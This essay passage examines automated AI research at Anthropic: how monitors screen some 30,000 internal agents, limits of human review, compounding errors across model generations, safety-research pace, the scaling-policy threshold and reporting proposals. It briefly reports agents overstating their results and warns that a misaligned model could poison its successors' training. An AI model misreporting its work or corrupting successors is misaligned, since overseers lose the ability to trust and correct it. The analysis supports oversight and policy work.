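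Universities and small laboratories would gain cheap research labour. In the TasteVal experiments, the best model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, so a university group could afford many more projects that need only one chip. But large laboratories would have access to the same labour, and they have far more chips. A small group that now competes through unusually good ideas would lose that advantage if anyone could get equally good ones by paying for an AI system.

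Laboratories may also become more secretive about their methods. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's cuts to METR's assessment partly by saying that the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Researchers who change jobs have always spread such knowledge, and a laboratory with few human researchers would have fewer people who could take it elsewhere.

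All of this gives an advantage to the company that automates first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop". Anthropic uses this phrase for a future in which agents build and train models themselves.

### Fifty cases a week

About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, far too many for people to follow, so the company relies on two automatic monitors. One checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August, Mint reports, it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to roughly 21,000. The other monitor examines the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

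Business Today puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per 1,000. This implies that the monitor covers 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see about one in every one to two million. If the 30,000 agents run around the clock, they work about 5 million hours a week, or 100,000 hours (about 50 years of full-time work) for each case a person sees.

Perhaps only 50 cases a week need a person's attention, but 50 may also be roughly the number the reviewers can handle. Anthropic calls these the highest-priority cases, which suggests that the system ranks the flagged transcripts and passes on the top few. If so, the number could stay at 50 even if the agents behaved ten times worse.

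Reading a random sample of the other transcripts wouldn't help much. If one in a million contains a serious problem, a person who reads 10,000 of them has only a 1% chance of finding one. The company could learn more by adding known examples of bad behaviour and counting how many the monitor catches, although this tests only for problems somebody has already thought of.

These monitors look for harmful behaviour, but somebody also has to check whether the agents' research is right. In the InnovationEval experiments, agents reported better results than their methods justified. If a laboratory's staff can carefully check 100 experiments a week, the share they check falls from 50% to 5% when agents go from running 200 experiments a week to 2,000.

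The laboratory could slow the agents to the pace of its reviewers, but it would risk falling behind competitors. It could use other models to check the work, though Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and note that recent models have become harder to oversee. Or people could check only the results behind expensive decisions, such as the choice of recipe for a large training run. People would then still direct the research, as the weak form of the claim requires, for as long as they could understand what they were approving.

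80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that as new models arrive faster, a laboratory has less time to verify that each one is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

### What a model passes on to its successors

A model that writes training data for its successor can pass on its habits along with its knowledge. NVIDIA had to remove some machine-written solutions from the training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra because they reflected a nationalistic slant in the model that wrote them. Errors can also spread this way. In the R-Zero experiment of 2025, a model was trained on its own most common answers, and the share of those answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, partly because the problems got harder. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that over many generations, training data also drift towards whatever the model checking them rates highly.

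A slight tendency to overstate results would be harder to spot than a political slant, which is fairly easy to notice in a written answer. A model with that tendency might also rate its successor's work too highly.

Such changes could also be deliberate. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have the same access as insiders to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and warn that an attacker who took control of an agent could subtly influence later systems. Chan and colleagues warn that a model with the wrong goals could "poison" the development of its successors.

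Clark uses a simple calculation to show how small errors could build up. Suppose a technique for making models behave as intended is 99.9% accurate, and every model passes the result on to the next. After $n$ generations, the accuracy is

$$q_n=0.999^n$$

which is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

Even at four generations a year, 50 generations would take over 12 years and 500 would take 125. The problem becomes urgent if generations get much shorter or the technique is less accurate. At 99% accuracy, the decline that takes 500 generations in Clark's example would take only 50.

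Clark also assumes that nobody ever corrects an error. Suppose instead that each generation gets a fraction $e$ of the correct behaviour wrong, while the laboratory fixes a fraction $c$ of the errors it inherited. Then

$$q_{n+1}=(1-e)\,q_n+c\,(1-q_n)$$

and accuracy eventually settles at $c/(c+e)$. With $e$ at 0.1%, as in Clark's example, the results are:

| Inherited errors fixed in each generation | Accuracy after 50 generations | Accuracy after 500 generations |
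| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 61% |
| 1% | 96% | 91% |
| 10% | 99% | 99% |

Even very weak correction prevents most of the decline, but only if the laboratory can recognise the errors. If a tenth of the new errors escape every test and so go uncorrected, they affect about 5% of the model's behaviour after 500 generations. They may also be the most serious errors, because training against a test favours errors that the test misses.

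A laboratory can also train and test every generation of models against the same human-written principles and examples, instead of having each model learn how to behave from the one before it, so that one generation's mistakes don't automatically become the next one's starting point. Keeping some original text in the training data limits model collapse in a similar way. This protection weakens if models start to write the principles and tests too. Clark worries that as AI systems contribute more of the research agenda for their own training, people may no longer understand what the changes mean.

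### Whether safety research can keep up

Agents could help find and correct these errors. They have already outperformed two human researchers on one well-defined safety problem, and Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety research in general.

Mint reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety work. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. If both figures use the same definitions, AI-driven research used at most about half of the total compute, because 12% of a larger portion would exceed the 6% that went to safety overall. Anthropic calls the figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute.

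The higher share for AI-driven research suggests that safety teams at Anthropic use agents heavily. Whether safety research keeps pace with research that makes models more capable also depends on how much of each still needs people. Suppose people must do 20% of safety research, because no automatic score can show that a model is trustworthy, but only 5% of capability research. By Amdahl's law, unlimited agents would make capability research up to 20 times faster and safety research at most five times faster. Safety would fall behind even if its share of compute never changed. The laboratory could respond by moving more of its people into safety work or slowing its capability research.

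### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. According to 80,000 Hours, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal by then and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached this point. By early November, it was warning in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the definition, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee. METR published its assessment on 5 November. In a comment quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Cotra concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic updated its filing to say that it had crossed the threshold, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența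 artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*.

Anthropic based this claim partly on how fast it expects its next models to make progress, so the claim could be right even if AI hasn't yet doubled the pace. METR's central figures imply that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, slightly short of double.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the increase is smaller. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord thinks the test scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic left out of the public version. That is a fair answer, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind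 are also sceptical. *Iron Makes Iron* says the sceptics object to the missing evidence and point to the rapid growth of Anthropic's spending on compute. METR had the records to rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

When Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood, with new safety and security steps.

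The threshold is about the speed of progress, so it is a poor warning sign for the strong form of the claim. Anthropic says it has crossed the threshold while people still direct the research. Another laboratory could remove all people from its research and never cross such a threshold if a chip shortage kept its progress slow.

*Iron Makes Iron* proposes a different limit. It accepts the use of AI to improve AI, which is a long-standing practice, but calls for laws that keep people in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". A person who signs every release without understanding it wouldn't be in control by that standard. A regulator would have to look at how people made their decisions, which is harder to measure than the pace of progress.

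### What companies would have to report

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring standard reports from the leading companies, to be shared with outside auditors. Their co-authors include Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The reports could cover:

- how the company divides research spending among people, experiments and the agents that do research;
- how much of the research AI contributes, and how fast methods and models are improving;
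- how the company uses and oversees AI in important research decisions, how it decides to give internal models wider use, and what has gone wrong.

The first item would help economists estimate whether progress can accelerate without more chips, and the second would fill much of the gap in reporting that Sarma and colleagues found. Comparing how well companies' models predict unseen text, as OpenAI proposes, would add another measure of progress. The third item comes closest to showing whether people still control the work.

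Existing rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use only in their own research or don't specify what to report about it. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that outside evaluators test such AI before staff start using it, or that inspectors work inside the companies, as they already do at American nuclear power stations. Governments could also arrange in advance a way to pause particular research workloads in a data centre. But a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing down every company except one it favoured.

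Companies can do some of this voluntarily. Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it wants other laboratories to publish measurements like its own. Slowing down is harder to do alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

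Reports from several companies could be usefully compared only if they all counted the same way, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet agree on what counts as a successful task. The company with the looser rule would appear closer to full automation.
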